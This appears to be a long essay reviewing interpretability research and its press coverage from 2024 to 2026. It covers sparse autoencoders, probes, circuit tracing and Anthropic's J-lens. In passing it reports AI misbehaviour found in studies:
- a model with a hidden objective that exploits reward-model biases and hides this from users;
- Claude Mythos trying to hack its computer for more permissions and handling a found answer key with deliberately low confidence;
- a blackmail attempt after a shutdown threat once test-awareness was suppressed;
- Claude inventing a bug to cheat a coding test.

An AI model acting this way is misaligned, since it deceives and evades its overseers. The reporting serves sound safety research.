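Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, said he was "a bit confused" by DeepMind's decision, perhaps because he and the team disagreed about what interpretability is for. He preferred to talk about "interpreter models" because he cared about interpreting models, regardless of the technique. He was excited about unsupervised learning, which needs no labels, and called it "the only way to actually learn something new".

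Neel Nanda answered that researchers had originally hoped for more than that. They wanted sparse autoencoders to find concepts nobody had thought to look for, represent each one cleanly, and ideally break a model's activations down completely. He still found the first hope promising, but thought it was a weaker claim by itself. The DeepMind team had tested the other two, and he thought a complete and clean set of concepts should have done better at detecting harmful requests.

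Samuel Marks, by then at Anthropic, did not think the experiment tested those two hopes. He expected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that handle unfamiliar data much better. He thought the team had tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts, an idea that is not specific to sparse autoencoders. He was grateful for the experiment, but thought interpretability researchers had shown "bad judgement" in choosing practical tasks.

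This is a good objection to the probes that used a few features, and Smith and colleagues had admitted similar doubts in their post. But it does not apply to the probe they ran on the dictionary's reconstruction, which was not limited to a few features.

Nanda replied that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result, and that he had changed his own mind for many reasons beyond it. He would have been happy if the features had come a close second. The size of the gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the dictionaries were bad. He agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks and asked for suggestions.

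Marks then set out how he thought people should interpret such failures. When a simple method matches a sparse autoencoder, researchers learn that the autoencoder's result was less impressive than it looked, and also that there are fewer tasks for which anyone needs interpretability. He gave three examples:

- In an exercise where teams investigated a model with a hidden flaw, semantic search, which looks for texts by meaning, turned out to be a good baseline.
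- Linear probes could also find the accidental patterns in datasets that features had revealed.
- In the gender-bias task from his own 2024 study, simply deleting gendered words worked well.

He thought the first example counted almost entirely against interpretability in general, since semantic search doesn't involve looking inside a model. He said the same of most cases where linear probes beat sparse autoencoders, because someone who uses a probe only to sort prompts, and never studies the direction it has learned, is not interpreting anything, even though the probe reads activations. Part of his defence of sparse autoencoders was therefore that the whole field shared the blame.

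Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, agreed with most of this. He said he had lowered his expectations of interpretability more broadly and now worked mainly on evaluations and other uses of model internals. He thought sparse autoencoders were still delivering too little for the effort the field had put into them, even counting "today's progress" at Anthropic. He found that work exciting but saw "a lot of ifs" before it would make a real difference to safety.

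### A complete inventory or a rough guide

In the comments, another DeepMind author compared sparse autoencoders to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without being told what the groups should be. The author said such methods give a useful first impression of a model or dataset, but often divide the data in ways nobody wants, with odd omissions that a person has to correct by hand. Once researchers have a hypothesis, the author wrote, a method that learns from labels will probably give better results. The author added that it was still unclear whether sparse autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that need neither access to a model's activations nor expensive training beforehand.

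Marks agreed with most of this, and said the comment had made him notice that many people had been excited about sparse autoencoders for a reason he did not share. They saw them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. He granted that these people "probably do have a big update to make". Ryan Greenblatt had doubted the same plan in 2024.

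He thought that "shitty, vague interpretability should already be useful" if interpretability is ever going to be useful. He had described this as a core idea of his research in April 2024, so he did not adopt it to explain away the negative results. DeepMind's own test was based on very similar reasoning. By this standard it was fair to demand practical results in 2025, and the remaining disagreement was about which tasks to try.

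Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He expected more from cases where people know what they are looking for but can't collect examples that isolate it. For example, developers might want a model to say what it believes is true, and train it on questions whose answers they know. A model that says whatever the developers believe would give the same answers, so the training labels can't distinguish the two. Developers who could read the features behind each answer might be able to tell which kind of model they had.

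The gender-bias study, in which Marks and his colleagues removed the features for gender, was a small example of this problem. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words had worked, which showed that the task was easier than he had thought and left him less confident that his method would work on harder cases.

One commenter asked whether the problem would come up in practice, since people could put the same effort into creating the missing data. They often could for questions with known answers, by including some that the model has reason to think the developers get wrong. They couldn't do this for questions nobody can answer, so a method trained on questions with known answers would have to generalize to those without. DeepMind's linear probes performed well enough on unfamiliar prompts to be mildly encouraging, but detecting a harmful request is very different from detecting an insincere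 answer.

### Whether a labelled probe was bound to win

Another objection in the comments was that the comparison was unfair. People like sparse autoencoders because they learn without labels and so might find the concepts a model actually uses, the commenter wrote, but DeepMind had started with a human concept and searched for it. Given clean examples of a concept, a linear probe is "in some sense the optimal tool for the job". The features also lose some of the information in the activations, so a probe trained on them could supposedly learn only a subset of what an ordinary linear probe can.

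A linear probe can't use all the information it receives, so the conclusion doesn't follow, although the point about information is correct. Suppose a model represents hot weather as 3 on some direction, mild weather as 0 and cold weather as −3. A linear probe trained on this number to detect extreme temperatures has to put either hot or cold on the wrong side of mild, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing. A dictionary with one feature for hot and another for cold gives 3 and 0 for hot weather, 0 and 0 for mild, and 0 and 3 for cold. Adding the two features separates extreme from mild weather perfectly, which is possible because of the ReLU step.

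Labels give linear probes a big advantage on data like their training data, and Smith and colleagues had said that a win there would not be surprising. The result on unfamiliar data was much harder to predict, because a probe trained on labels can learn anything that separates the training examples, including question marks. The tests in which Kantamneni and colleagues made labels scarce or unreliable should also have reduced the probe's advantage, but sparse autoencoder features brought no consistent gain there either. So the probe's win was not guaranteed, and clean labels alone don't explain it.

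The commenter's stronger argument is that a model might use a concept close but not identical to harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent". A dictionary that captured this concept perfectly would do badly on DeepMind's test because it was accurate about the model. The commenter imagined a correlation of 0.98 between the two concepts. If half the prompts are harmful and the disagreements go equally in both directions, the concepts would differ on one prompt in a hundred, and a yes-or-no feature for the model's concept would have an AUROC of 0.99. That loss is small, but the concepts might differ much more often on prompts that disguise harmful intent in unfamiliar ways.

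The commenter compared the problem to that of a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honour differs slightly from his own. Understanding their idea helps him predict what they will do, but it may not help him much in getting them to fight with honour as he understands it.

To test this, the commenter proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead of a human label, for example whether it would refuse after reading part of a prompt. DeepMind's labels were unsuitable for this because they did not record whether the model complied. But if both kinds of probe were trained on refusals, the original complaint would apply again, since the linear probe would learn from labels for the thing being tested.

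A better experiment would train both probes on the human labels and then, without retraining them, examine the prompts on which they disagree. Each probe might flag 100 prompts that the other does not. If the model refuses 80 of the prompts flagged only by the feature probe and 20 of those flagged only by the linear probe, the features probably track something the model acts on, even where the human labels count them as wrong. If it refuses no more of the first group than of the second, it becomes much less plausible that the features track a different concept from the labels.

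Researchers would then need to intervene on the model's activations, because a detector can predict refusals using signals that don't cause them. They could remove the feature directions in one run and the linear probe's direction in another, and compare how much the refusals change. They should start with undisguised requests, since a model may recognise that a disguised request is harmful and still answer it.

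A good result for the features would support the claim that a dictionary describes the model, but it would not make the dictionary better at filtering harmful requests. Nanda's answer to Marks also applies here. If people justify sparse autoencoders on practical grounds, the method should help with tasks they care about, such as detecting harmful intent.

### Amodei's history of the field

In April, Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* gave a much more hopeful account. It described early successes with image models, such as finding a neuron that identifies cars partly by detecting wheels beneath them. According to Amodei, progress on language models was then held up because their neurons had mixed meanings, until sparse autoencoders solved the problem. He wrote that Anthropic had since moved on from features to circuits, which show the steps in a model's reasoning.

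Amodei wrote that Anthropic had been "able to find over 30 million features" in Claude 3 Sonnet. That figure is the full size of the largest dictionary, including dead features. Anthropic's three dictionaries together have only about 15 million live features, with a lot of overlap. Tom's Guide had also used the full dictionary size when it counted OpenAI's features.

He did not mention DeepMind's results or the other comparisons with simpler methods in the essay. He acknowledged "a gap from abstract theory to practical value" and cited the exercise with the hidden flaw as a step towards closing it. Several teams had found the flaw, and some of them had made productive use of interpretability tools. That is compatible with what Marks had said about the exercise a month earlier, but the essay left out the fact that semantic search had also done well.

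His best argument for interpretability does not depend on these successes. Developers train models to behave well in tests, so good behaviour in a test may show only that the training worked on that test. Examining the model's internals could provide an independent check, as long as nobody uses the results in training. Sensitivity matters most for such a check, but researchers had hardly measured it for safety features.

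Amodei said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, while Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into the field, a month after DeepMind's team had suggested that it was putting too much into one part of the field. The two positions are compatible because his optimism rested mainly on circuits and on testing models with interpretability tools, and DeepMind had not given up on interpretability. But the circuits depended on a type of dictionary that Smith and colleagues had also doubted.

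He wrote openly that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially to gain "a unique advantage" in industries that need explanations for decisions.

### A case against the whole approach

The broadest criticism came on 15 May, when Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that more than a decade of trying to explain models through their neurons and circuits had produced almost nothing. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and has long been sceptical of this kind of work.

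The essay opens by contrasting DeepMind's decision with Amodei's optimism, but its two versions describe the decision differently. The newsletter version describes Google DeepMind as "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability", which is wrong because the team had cut back only one line of interpretability research. The version on the website of AI Frontiers, the essay's publisher, correctly refers to DeepMind researchers and to sparse autoencoders.

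Hendrycks and Hiscott compared language models to weather systems and brains, which scientists usually study through large-scale patterns rather than molecule by molecule or neuron by neuron. They doubted that anyone could condense a model that fills terabytes into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If that were possible, they wrote, the model itself might be able to be much simpler. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford, describes the similar view that faithful explanations become more complex along with the system until they are no use to people.

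This is a strong argument against expecting one readable account of an entire model, but a weaker one against the rough, partial interpretability Marks had in mind, because a short answer to a narrow question doesn't have to summarise the model. A doctor can see on a scan that a bone is broken without a theory of the whole body. But the point about unusual cases still applies, as feature absorption shows.

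They supported the argument with five examples, the last of which was sparse autoencoders. An older example was maps of the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model. A 2020 paper found that these maps barely changed when parts of the model were set to random values. In another example, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the model Chinchilla did a single task, but their explanation worked less well when the format changed slightly. The examples show a pattern of early excitement followed by disappointment, but to establish that returns were "roughly nonexistent", as the essay claims, the writers would also have had to examine the field's best results.

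As an alternative, they recommended representation engineering, which Hendrycks had helped develop. It starts with a concept such as honesty and looks for the corresponding pattern of activity across many neurons. The method differs less from sparse autoencoders than the essay suggests, because a feature's direction is also a pattern across many neurons. The main difference is that people choose the concept first in representation engineering.

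DeepMind's result fits this preference quite well, since the linear probe that performed best also started with a chosen concept and read its direction from the activations. The result is a poor argument against looking inside models in general. Representation engineering would also have to be compared with the same simple baselines. In AxBench, prompting had steered models much better than the difference between average activations, a simple way to find a concept's direction.

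One reader replied beneath the newsletter that representation engineering also makes a doubtful assumption, that a concept keeps the same direction in every context. Another reader had studied a small Llama model trained further on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*. He reported that 13 of the 15 features specific to the extra training looked readable but had almost no effect on the model's predictions when removed. But when he grouped features that tended to be active together, removing three of the five groups had two to seven times the effect of removing the best single feature. He concluded that the two approaches were less distinct than the essay claimed. The first finding is a useful warning that a readable feature may have little effect on predictions. The second is less surprising, because removing several features at once will often do more than removing one.

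*SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post prompted by the essay, described the essay as a criticism of Anthropic's focus on sparse autoencoders, although only one paragraph of it is about them. A result about particular dictionaries for one model had been used as evidence against a whole field, and a reader then narrowed it to a dispute with Anthropic, which had not run the experiment.

Ten days before the AI Frontiers essay, Nanda (2025) had taken a position between Amodei's and that of Hendrycks and Hiscott. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a post written in a personal capacity, he did not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems, through interpretability or anything else, but he still considered interpretability worth investing in as one of several layers of defence. In July he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become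 "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. His interviewer, Wiblin, summarised the more modest hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time.

### What journalists wrote about circuit tracing

Anthropic's two papers introduced circuit tracing, which uses a network called a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder learns to reproduce what parts of a model compute, and it has a very large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. For a single prompt, researchers estimate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer, then draw the connections as a graph.

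Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder learns a dictionary of features, but it learns how the model gets from one point to later ones. Smith and colleagues had also expressed doubts about transcoders. One of those colleagues, Callum McDougall, was among the many co-authors on the second Anthropic paper. That paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison (2025) told his readers that Anthropic's work extended the features behind Golden Gate Claude.

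Fortune, TIME and VentureBeat reported on the papers. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI’s ‘black box’*, wrote that Anthropic's researchers "say" they had made a breakthrough, but in the next sentence he referred to "the breakthrough" as a fact. He compared the method to the fMRI scans neuroscientists use. VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic was revealing "for the first time" how such systems process information and make decisions, much as it had announced a first glimpse of the AI mind in 2024.

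The best evidence in these articles came from interventions, which the researchers used to check what the features supposedly meant. Claude had completed a couplet by rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit", and the researchers found signs that the model already represented "rabbit" before it started the line. Perrigo reported in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* that when the researchers suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended in "jaguar", and when they suppressed only "rabbit", it ended in "habit". VentureBeat described a similar test in which the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. After the researchers replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

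Each of the three outlets also reported that the method captured only part of the model's computation or that it took hours of human work even for short prompts. Kahn gave the most detail, writing that the method approximates the model and does not capture attention, the process that determines which parts of a prompt most influence the model's output. Perrigo was less consistent. He wrote that the tool let researchers see "in perfect HD" which neurons, features and circuits were active at each step, but near the end he wrote that they had no visibility at all into much of the network. Researchers could see the raw activations that clearly, but not the features and circuits.

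VentureBeat ended its article with Joshua Batson of Anthropic saying that "the work has really just begun", the same words that ended its 2024 article. It also quoted him as saying that understanding a model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them". That describes well what the 2024 features lacked, but it is an odd limitation to report for circuit tracing, which Anthropic had developed to show how a model uses its features.

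Other outlets used familiar images. In *Anthropic Develops AI 'Microscope' to Reveal the Hidden Mechanics of LLM Thought*, Waters (2025) wrote of "a rare glimpse" into hidden reasoning. According to the headline of Pastor's *AI Models Have Always Been a Big Black Box*, the box had kept users from knowing how models think "until now". TechSpot was more sceptical and called language models one of the least understood mass-market technologies ever.

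The articles in Fortune, TIME and VentureBeat did not mention DeepMind's negative results. This is a minor omission, because they came out one day after DeepMind's post and the journalists had probably prepared at least some of the material in advance. It matters more that none of the three quoted a researcher from outside Anthropic or discussed whether a simpler method could have found the same things. Even without DeepMind's post, the journalists had reason to raise that question, because other researchers had published comparisons in the preceding months. TIME also retold the story of Golden Gate Claude without mentioning that researchers had since tested how well such features work.

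Two web searches found no news reports about the DeepMind post. The searches did not include news archives, so this is only partial evidence that the press ignored it, and short or specialist reports may well exist. By contrast, three large outlets covered the circuit-tracing papers on the day they came out.

The difference in coverage may reflect how the work was presented rather than a bias towards Anthropic. Anthropic offered interviews and a story about a rhyming rabbit, while DeepMind's researchers published informal, technical notes on a specialist forum. The post did get attention there, and a moderator selected it for wider display, praising its authors for reporting negative results and for being careful about how far those results should change anyone's mind.

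## Research use and press coverage from late 2025 to 2026

AI companies kept using sparse autoencoders after Google DeepMind cut back its research on them in March 2025, mostly alongside probes and other tools to investigate individual failures. Journalists moved on to newer methods. By the summer of 2026, they were describing Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which doesn't need a dictionary, in bolder language than they had used in 2024.

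### Audits and system cards

The best-known audit used the model with a hidden flaw that Marks and Amodei had both discussed in spring 2025. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that the model acted as if the reward models that score answers during training had fixed biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. It tailored its answers to these biases and hid this from users. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this hidden objective. The fourth could only chat with the model, while the others had its weights and training data.

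This was a fairer test than most of the 2024 examples, because the organisers knew the right answer and the teams did not. It also included semantic search, the baseline that Marks had pointed to. Features helped, but a team with the training data could probably have found the answer without them. They would be more useful to an outside auditor if a company refused to share that data.

OpenAI reported a similar use in June 2025. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in one narrow subject could make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, and OpenAI's researchers compared how active each feature was before and after such training. One feature that became much more active normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made an ordinary model misbehave, and turning it down in a misbehaving model reduced the problem. The researchers hadn't been looking for this feature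 in particular, so this looks like the kind of discovery that defenders of sparse autoencoders had promised. Other researchers provided the closest thing to a baseline. They found a direction with a similar effect in smaller models by subtracting average activations. Their method didn't need a sparse autoencoder, but it also didn't supply the texts that let people guess what the direction stood for.

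Anthropic used features in the system card (a long report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. The blogger Scott Alexander summarised the work in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* on Astral Codex Ten. Mythos sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions. Anthropic's researchers found that features for security risks, unsafe code and persistence after failure were active when it did so. When they blocked the features for security risks and unsafe code, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise that an action was a bad idea.

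The result is useful because it contradicted the obvious guess. In 2024 TIME reported that researchers could alter Claude's behaviour by suppressing features for things like fraud and manipulation. Anyone who tried to make Mythos safer this way could have made it worse, and they could not have learned from the labels alone how the model used these features.

Anthropic used other tools for other questions in the same card, including a linear probe to track whether Mythos recognised that it was in a test. Another model, which Anthropic had trained to describe activations in plain English, helped to explain what happened when Mythos came across an answer key. It produced a description saying that a very confident answer would look suspicious, and Mythos did give the right answer with low confidence. Astral Codex Ten's account of the hacking investigation doesn't mention any test of whether one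 of these tools would have led to the same explanation as the features.

These three cases answer part of Casper's criticism. The researchers started with a fault and then looked for features, the reverse of what Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude, and they didn't choose the faults to make a good demonstration. But much of the work was exploratory, and in OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations the company that built the model also reported the result. Readers can't know how many similar searches failed. Casper had also asked for a fair comparison with a suitable baseline, and only the hidden-objective exercise came close to providing one.

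Google DeepMind's team took that demand furthest. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, a post of 1 December 2025, Nanda and his colleagues gave up the complete reverse-engineering of large models as their main goal. They proposed choosing problems that matter for safety, measuring progress on concrete tasks and trying simple methods first. Their company still supplied other researchers with dictionaries, releasing Gemma Scope 2 the same month. Four years or so is a short time to test a goal as ambitious as reverse-engineering a language model, but a team that expects dangerous systems soon has a good reason not to wait.

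### Optimists and sceptics

In *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho of the interpretability company Goodfire argued for continuing interpretability research. He pointed out that biologists have to work with indirect measurements, while researchers can read every number in a neural network and repeat any experiment. He estimated that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time, so he thought it was too early to give up. His best example was an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, and Ho thought better tools might have let them find the cause. Linear probes are least useful for problems like this one, because nobody had a set of labelled examples beforehand.

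Ho also argued that methods which learn without labels and improve with more computing power have won repeatedly in machine learning, and he counted sparse autoencoders among them. His argument leaves out that those methods won because people could measure their success directly, for example by testing how well a language model predicts text. Anthropic's researchers had doubted in 2024 that a dictionary's loss was such a measure. Ho did not discuss how sparse autoencoders had compared with simpler methods, though he wrote that success was not guaranteed. He also has a commercial interest in Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

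His case was stronger for scientific models, whose features people can compare with known facts. Goodfire had recovered a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. In September 2025, Lius reported in The Scientist (*Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*) that a team at MIT had applied sparse autoencoders to protein models. The team could uncover information about a protein's family and functions from a single sequence of amino acids. Biologists can check labels of this kind more directly than anyone can check a label like "deception". Lius also quoted a biophysicist outside the study, who described it in familiar terms as a look under the hood of "what was previously kind of a black box".

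Sceptics have complained about the cost of sparse autoencoders as well as their performance. Training Gemma Scope's dictionaries would cost roughly $210,000 to $350,000 at cloud prices, not counting running Gemma and storing its activations. The same money would pay for a very large number of linear probes. But it comes to less than $900 for each of the more than 400 dictionaries, and anyone can download them. The objection is stronger for a company that needs new dictionaries for every large model it releases.

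Researchers also disagree about benchmarks. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that a field still working out its goals needs room to explore without fixed measures of success. That is reasonable for early research, but it favours famous laboratories, whose results get attention whether or not they outperform other methods. Outsiders need a shared benchmark to show that their ideas are better. Anthropic could easily build a new one, since a university group built AxBench in a few months on a small budget.

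In *AI interpretability is further along than I thought*, a friendly essay for programmers, Goedecke called sparse autoencoders the first interpretability approach with "real, tangible consequences for working with models" and gave Golden Gate Claude as the best example. He imagined ticking a box to turn up a model's "John Carmack" features when he wanted good code. He noted that the existing trick is to ask the model to write like John Carmack. Asking had worked best in AxBench.

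### What the J-space paper did

Anthropic published the paper by Gurnee and colleagues on 6 July 2026. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, either next or later on. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations there would alter the activations in the final layer. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. To read a new set of activations h, they computed

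word scores = U · norm(Jh)

where norm rescales the numbers and U is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary.

The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to a single text. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British writer on the Napoleonic Wars, in whose text the idea of an enemy makes the word "France" more likely. With invented numbers, strengthening the direction for enemies might raise the score for "France" by 3 in that text and by 0 in 999 others, for an average of 0.003. Strengthening a direction for the French state might raise the score by 2 in every text, for an average of 2.

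A typical set of activations in the middle layers contained about 25 of these word directions, which together never explained more than 10% of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues called this part of the activations the J-space and argued that it works somewhat like the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory of conscious access. In one test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then tried to make it name a substitute. They split the model's representation of the substitute into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. The part inside put the substitute among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

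The researchers used sparse autoencoders in a supporting role, as a check. They found that only a small fraction of features pointed in J-space directions, while the others mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping. The model's next layer amplified the features closest to the J-space most strongly, in some layers even more than the J-lens's own directions. Gurnee and colleagues took this as a sign that such features may come closer to the real workspace, because the J-lens can only find concepts with single-token names. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, which counts in their favour, although the paper was about a different method.

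The researchers also tested the J-lens on the model with the hidden objective. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 words even when the prompt was an ordinary question, such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler method that reads every layer as if it were the last, found neither word in the model with the objective. The comparison was fair and the J-lens did better, but the researchers knew which words to look for. Someone who didn't would have had to pick them out from unremarkable words such as "chat" and "assistant".

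Another experiment reused a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is also having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. In most of the altered runs it still refused, on ethical grounds.

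Eryk Salvaggio had criticised the coverage of an earlier version of this scenario in Tech Policy Press in June 2025. He wrote that the testers had staged the situation and left the model only two options, so its text about blackmail came from the prompt, not from moral reasoning. The J-lens result supports his point about the staging and also gives developers a reason to look inside a model, because part of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. The result does not affect his other argument, which distinguished interpretability from transparency. By transparency he meant publishing things such as system prompts, training data and the criteria for choosing that data, which a company could do without understanding how its model works internally.

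The J-lens, like a deception feature, may miss some misaligned reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues did not claim that all such reasoning passes through the J-space, and they thought that a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it. A J-lens word list with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence of good intentions.

### Headlines and caveats in 2026

In February 2026, before the J-space paper, The New Yorker ran a long profile of Anthropic, Lewis-Kraus's *What Is Claude? Anthropic Doesn't Know, Either*. Its tone was very different from that of the 2024 articles. Lewis-Kraus began by describing a language model as a pile of small numbers, then took up the view of Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University, that it is all right not to know what a language model is. The profile still used the old metaphors. Interpretability researchers were "new cartographers", and in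 the subheading they were examining Claude's neurons and putting it on the therapy couch.

Lewis-Kraus also described Anthropic itself as a black box. Outsiders could visit only two of the ten floors it occupied, and a chaperone took him to the bathroom. The evidence is limited in a similar way, because outside researchers have never been able to examine the inside of a Claude model for themselves.

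In May Anthropic announced another technique, natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of English and back. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, thought it worked well enough to use, but complained that the press release omitted three structural problems acknowledged in the paper. Anthropic's public summary of its 2024 results had similarly left out inconvenient details.

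By July, headlines that had once described looking inside a model were describing reading its thoughts. The Decoder, which had written in 2024 of shining a light into the black box, now ran the headline *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic says it can read Claude's "thoughts", and The News International published *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*. Axios, which had announced a map of a language model's brain in 2024, chose *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). That headline attributes the claim to the company, but it makes Claude sound like a person.

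Anthropic had supplied much of this language. It wrote in its public summary that the J-space "reveals internal thoughts that don't appear in the model's output". The technical paper's language was hardly more restrained, and Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in it. Anthropic also used the Golden Gate Bridge again, in a video where Claude was told to think about the bridge and then copied out an unrelated sentence. While Claude copied the sentence, "bridge" and "California" appeared in its J-space.

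Caveats appeared earlier in articles than in 2024, but they were about whether Claude is conscious or has feelings, whereas most of the 2024 caveats had concerned the method. Axios wrote in its second paragraph that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything; in 2024 it had left its caveats until late in the article. The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden ‘thinking’ workspace* also said that the company did not claim to have proved Claude conscious, and added that earlier claims of this kind had met with scepticism. Readers needed those warnings, but Axios did not mention that the J-lens gives only an approximate and incomplete picture, or that it is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues state both limitations plainly.

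The most careful of these accounts came from MIT Technology Review's newsletter, The Algorithm, in which James O'Donnell interviewed his colleague Will Douglas Heaven. Heaven disliked brain comparisons because they make models seem more capable of human-like things than they are, though he admitted that people lack a better vocabulary. He observed that Anthropic benefits greatly from the story that it has built a mysterious technology and will also be the one to explain it. He saw the result more as another step than as something useful by itself.

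Even so, Heaven said that all this had been hidden until Anthropic developed its new technique. That overstates the technique's novelty, since Gurnee and colleagues wrote that the older logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably. His favourite example, that Claude decided to cheat on a coding test when the word "panic" appeared, is also uncertain. In the paper, Claude was looking for a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, and invented one when it found none. "Panic" is the standard term for a kernel crash, so the word may have reflected just the subject of the task or, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest, something like alarm, and a list of single words isn't enough to tell which.

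Anthropic invited more outside scrutiny this time. It released code for the J-lens and a demonstration on open models, so other researchers could try the method. It also published commentaries by outsiders. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote that the paper changed during their discussions with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. Casper had complained in 2024 that Anthropic avoided peer review, and this exchange is a step towards it. But the two neuroscientists are leading proponents of the workspace theory, and they wrote about consciousness, not whether the J-lens is a good auditing tool.

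Some readers were tiring of the announcements. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, opened with the news that Anthropic had managed to monitor Claude's internal thoughts, followed by the question "Again?"

Astral Codex Ten was unusual in telling a wide audience what had gone wrong with sparse autoencoders. The post, online by early September 2026, explained that teams mapping the same model got different results, that features were vaguer than they had seemed, and that sparse autoencoders had generally failed to beat simpler methods at useful work such as lie detection. This is a fair summary of the tests from 2024 to 2026. However, Anthropic did find readable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the post goes too far in suggesting that methods that worked on toy models then failed on real ones. The post also says the method is still good enough for some everyday work, citing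 the Mythos investigation.

### A dispute about neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire who had worked on interpretability at OpenAI, published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts, the problem that sparse autoencoders were supposed to solve. For example, one neuron in an image model had become famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK, he now thinks it detects a pointed, V-shaped outline, which also appears in fox faces and some flames.

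Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reported that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 had one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, he put the share at about 90%, apparently counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. With a sample of 500, the 70% figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, since a broad enough description will cover almost any set of examples. Nanda made this objection, and IBTimes UK quoted him as saying that the work was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

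Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, pointed out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. He also relayed an observation that many of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees outside interpretability, while specialists such as Leo Gao called the essay fine. One of those employees thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* looked forward to a near-perfect "brain scan" that would monitor models for deception, a metaphor TIME had used in 2024. Its writer added that Cammarata might well be wrong.

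Coverage of this dispute was more balanced than most of the 2024 articles. IBTimes UK and Hindustan Times reported Nanda's doubts alongside the claim. Hindustan Times explained his worry that knowing part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee knowing all of it. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

Cammarata's claim challenges the case for sparse autoencoders, and it comes from a company that has defended them. He attributes the apparent muddle in single neurons to several ordinary, mostly fixable problems rather than superposition, and thinks a network's own mechanisms are the parts people can interpret. If he is right, a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would be an unnecessary step in many cases. He calls the idea a working hypothesis, and the technical paper that should let others check it has not yet been published.
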